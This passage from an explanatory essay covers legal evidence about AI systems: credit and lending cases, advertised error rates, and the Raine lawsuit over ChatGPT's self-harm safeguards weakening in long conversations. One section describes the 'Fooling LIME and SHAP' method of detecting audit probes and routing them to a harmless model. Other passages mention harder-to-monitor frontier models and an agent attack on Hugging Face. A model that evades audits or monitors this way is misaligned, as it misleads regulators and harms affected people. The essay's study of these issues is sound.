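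Goldman Sachs also explained its decision for each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. These explanations were consistent with its credit policy, but they would not have cleared the bank on their own, since a bank can usually find some lawful reason for a low limit. The regression was better evidence because it covered everyone who applied in New York over the period, and the bank could not pick the cases.

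The regression compares people with equivalent credit files, though, so it cannot detect bias in the files themselves. The department found couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage. If that is usually the husband, and a model rewards mortgages, women will get lower limits and the difference will look legitimate in the regression. The department acknowledged that unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem.

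It also criticised Goldman Sachs for a lack of transparency. The law required reasons for refusals but not for low limits, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. The bank had the information to explain these decisions, but its customers couldn't get it. It dropped the waiting period and raised the limits of both women in the best-known complaints within days.

### Records that a lender did not keep

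The student lender Earnest had much less to show. In July 2025 it paid $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, so no court tested them.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, describes how wrong reasons got into refusal letters. Employees who refused an application by hand had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, which at various times lacked education-related inputs that the lending model scored. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a second model to generate the reasons. When that model produced none, an employee with no insight into the lending model had to work out why it had refused the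 applicant.

Other allegations were about missing records. Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required staff to certify in writing that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any certifications. An unused policy like this is probably worse than having no policy, because an investigator can hold the company to its own standard.

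Until 2018, underwriters could also overrule the model, with no standard way to record why. The investigators therefore turned to internal messages, in which underwriters discussed their own biases and whether colleagues were misapplying adjustments. When a company keeps no formal record of a decision, its chat logs may be used as evidence of how the decision was made.

Earnest now has to keep most of the records that were missing. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, the decision, the price and any later repayment history. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and fair lending test results. For refusal letters, it needs methods to ensure that its lending models are interpretable and to validate every reason in every letter. These duties are far more specific than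 anything in the federal banking guidance. The settlement doesn't stop borrowers or other authorities from bringing their own claims.

### Published figures as deceptive claims

Regulators can also use a company's published claims against it. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's Office alleged that the company had made deceptive claims about accuracy, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately.

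A rate that low takes a great deal of evidence. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe error, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 only if

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which means checking about 300,000 summaries. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of work. A company could have software do the checking, but then the figure is only as good as the software.

How an error rate is defined matters as much as the number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 severe errors. If the rate were per 100,000 sentences and each summary had 20 sentences, it would mean 1,080.

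The US Federal Trade Commission has brought similar cases. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the images came from about 100,000 people. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which said its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In independent tests, the tool scored 53% on general text. Both companies settled.

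The Commission's long-standing policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A model card on a sales page could well count as advertising, so the lender in the loan example should have its test results on file before it publishes an error rate.

### A system card quoted against its developer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed later by their lawyers at Edelson PC, relies partly on the system card for GPT-5, which included GPT-4o's results for comparison. GPT-4o scored 100% in tests with single requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

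The lawyers argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely on isolated questions, so its perfect scores concealed the danger. They also quote a post OpenAI published the day the parents sued, in which the company said its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

The two scores are good evidence that a perfect result on single questions can mislead. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o, because the card came out 15 months after the release and four months after Adam's death. The lawyers write only that the card "suggests" how OpenAI had tested the model. If the two tests used different requests, harder ones could account for part of the drop. Test reports from spring 2024 would be much better evidence of what OpenAI knew, and the parents can seek them through the court.

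The complaint also quotes successive versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted self-harm. Under the May 2024 version, it was to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". The parents' lawyers say OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard. OpenAI can point to the crisis resources in the same passage, and to a later version under which the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. These rules are evidence of OpenAI's intentions rather than of ChatGPT's behaviour, which the chat logs record.

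In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined the case with 11 others, over his parents' opposition, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers predicted 50 or more. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that the families were still in court in December 2026.

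On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, also announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary lawsuit, the person who sues has to prove the claim, which is hard when the other side holds the model and all the records. Several areas of law move part of that burden to the organisation:

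| Area of law | What the claimant or authority shows | What the organisation then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An automated decision and a request for an explanation | Demonstrate that it complied |
| US discrimination law, where courts accept claims about unintended effects | A neutral rule does much more harm to one group | Justify the rule by a business need |
| California product liability | The product's design caused an injury | Show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, under one of the state's two tests |
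| EU product liability, new rules | Enough facts to make the claim plausible | Disclose relevant evidence |

Under the California rule, if the parents in the Raine case prove that GPT-4o's design caused Adam's death, OpenAI may have to justify that design, and its testing records would become part of its defence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so supplying only the model weights would not be enough.

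The court must presume that a product was defective if the developer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Judges will have to decide whether a missing technical file under the AI Act counts as such a breach. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, but it needs records to do so.

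The directive does not help a refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission had proposed a separate law that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in a wider range of claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Safe harbours

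Some laws instead reward a company for its records. Colorado's 2024 act would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care against discrimination if it followed the act's requirements. It also offered a defence to a company that found a violation through testing or internal review and fixed it, if the company also followed NIST's risk framework or a comparable one.

The 2026 replacement dropped both. Companies still have 60 days to fix violations, but the attorney general can deny this period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years.

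The new Colorado law gives legal value to the part of a model card that documents the system's purpose. In a discrimination case, courts will divide liability by fault, and a developer generally won't be liable if the deployer used the system outside that purpose. If the model card rules out mortgages and a bank uses the model for them anyway, the bank will probably be liable for any resulting discrimination. It can't use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the developer, because the law makes such terms void.

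Texas has kept a defence like Colorado's old one. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing or internal review and substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. During an investigation, the state attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics and known limitations. A good model card would already contain most of this information.

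Under Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, suppliers can defend themselves against some licensing charges if they have kept records of the model's training data and their safety work, and have filed a policy with the state.

### The Commission's questions

In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what each company changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission is still gathering information, but the campaigners who signed the open letter on the AI Act want it to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

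Their complaint that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations applies here, since each company counts its own incidents. A low count could come from a safe model or from poor monitoring. The Commission can check some answers against other people's records. For example, its technology chief has mentioned an attack on the platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Hugging Face presumably has its own logs. An incident that stayed inside the developer's network would be much harder to verify.

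### Can an explanation show that a model does not discriminate?

A lender accused of discrimination may want to show that its explanations never mention race or sex. This is trivially true of race if the model doesn't take race as an input. The attribution for race is then zero for every applicant because there is no race input to vary.

Earnest's use of the "cohort default rate" shows why that isn't enough. This is the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, and Massachusetts alleged that using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Suppose a model takes off two points for each percentage point of a college's default rate, and the rate averages 5% for applicants in one group and 11% in another. The first group loses 10 points on average and the second loses 22. Every refusal letter could accurately cite the college's default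 rate, but the letters alone would not reveal the 12-point gap.

Explanations can be useful once someone has found such a gap. If the lender uses the same reference applicant for everyone, Shapley values also split the gap between two groups' average scores exactly by input:

average score in A − average score in B = Σₖ (average φₖ in A − average φₖ in B)

If the total gap were 15 points, this calculation would attribute 12 of them to the college's default rate. An investigator would then know that the lender has to justify using that rate. Whether the lender can do so depends on how well the rate predicts repayment, which attributions don't measure.

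A developer can also deliberately hide a model's discrimination from explanation tools, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial records, which often look unlike those of real people. The researchers added a detector that recognised such records and sent them to a harmless second model, so the tools mostly described the harmless model while the original discriminated against real applicants.

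In defence of explanations, few lenders would go that far, and an examiner with the source code could find the detector. But Bordt and colleagues seem right that an examiner with that much access should start by comparing the decisions for each group, as New York did with Goldman Sachs. An explanation can be good evidence that a model discriminates, for instance if changing only an applicant's sex changes the result, but it is poor evidence that the model doesn't.

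### What gives a record weight

In American courts, opponents can generally use a company's model card against it. A company that wants to rely on its own card usually has to show that staff wrote it as a regular part of their work, at or near the time of the events it records. Judges are wary of records written with a lawsuit in mind, so a lender gains little from writing a thorough card after a complaint arrives.

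The record must also describe the version of the model that made the decision. Because OpenAI dates its Model Specs, both sides of a dispute can establish which rules applied on a given day. If Earnest keeps its new inventory properly, an investigator will be able to do the same for its lending models.

Being able to reproduce a decision can partly make up for explaining it late. Goldman Sachs explained its decisions to New York's Department of Financial Services afterwards, but the department could compare the explanations with the bank's data and credit policy. If a lender keeps the inputs, the model version and the settings of its explanation method, someone can rerun a refusal and check whether it produces the same score and reasons.

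A record can pass all these tests and still be false. If an Earnest employee picked the wrong reason from the menu, the record could still have been made on the day, about the right application, and been retrievable years later. The lender also needs evidence that its reasons match what lowered the score, such as results from a test with planted causes.

Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to check the evidence, and that check is most useful when they choose the cases. Pieces can satisfy Texas by using an outside auditor, and New York ran its own regression.

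### A complaint about the refused loan

Suppose the applicant who scored 580 is 23, and version 3.2 of the lender's model refused her in April 2026. Her letter lists missed payments, but these were paused student loan payments that her credit bureau had misreported. These records would bear on her complaint:

| Record | What it helps to show | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of her inputs, the model version and the score | The model did score missed payments | The lender has deleted version 3.2 |
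| Note from March 2026 fixing the reference applicant at 700 | The lender did not choose her reasons to suit itself | It wrote the note after she complained |
| Test of the explanation method with planted causes | The method finds what lowers a score | It tested a different kind of model |
| Rerun of her application without the missed payments | The false entry cost her the loan | Only the lender can run the model |
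| Internal card with the under-25 defect | When the lender knew about a problem | The entry has no date |

The log is evidence that the lender's letter was accurate. If the reference applicant has no missed payments, a rerun with that one input corrected gives the applicant 658 points, above the pass mark of 620. This gives her a strong case for a correction and a new decision, though the credit bureau made the original error.

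Without the note about the reference applicant, the lender could switch to a different reference applicant who had missed just as many payments, then claim that the false entry had no effect.

The internal card could help either side, depending on the dates. In April the entry read "cause unknown, investigation due by June", which suggests the lender had noticed a problem and was investigating it. If the analyst traced the fault to the student loans in May and the lender refused another young applicant for the same reason in September, the card would be evidence that the lender knew about the fault and did nothing about it.

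If the lender instead asked a chatbot to explain the refusal after the complaint, the answer would have almost no value as evidence, because the chatbot didn't make the decision and might give a different account the next day.

### Whether legal exposure makes organisations write less

The Raine case could discourage OpenAI from publishing test results, since the parents' lawyers could quote the 73.5% only because the GPT-5 system card included GPT-4o. But leaving GPT-4o out would probably only have delayed them, because they can demand internal test results through the court. To avoid the figure altogether, a company would have to skip the test, which would be much worse for users than a less detailed card.

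Disclosing too little also carries legal risks. Massachusetts held the absence of tests and certifications against Earnest, two German authorities fined companies for saying too little, and European courts will presume a defect if a developer withholds evidence. Companies may therefore publish vague statements rather than nothing. The lender's published card says "accuracy may vary between groups", which is true but nearly useless both to anyone suing over the 13% error rate and to a bank deciding whether to license the model.

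There is little direct evidence of how much companies withhold for this reason. Anthropic's September 2026 system card disclosed several unflattering results, a year after the Raines sued. This is evidence against a general decline in disclosure, but Anthropic was not the defendant, and a company can still leave its worst findings out of a long card. OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps out of candour, legal caution or both.

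US credit law already contains a partial remedy. A lender that voluntarily tests its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example by sending in people who pose as borrowers, can keep the results confidential as long as it corrects any likely violation. This privilege covers only tests that produce new information, not the analysis of existing loan files, so the lender that found a 13% error rate by splitting its old loans by age would get no protection.

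Congress could extend the privilege to such analyses on the same condition. Claimants would lose access to the lender's own findings but could still seek the loan files and have an expert repeat the analysis. An attorney general or a large consumer group could afford that, but a single refused applicant probably couldn't.
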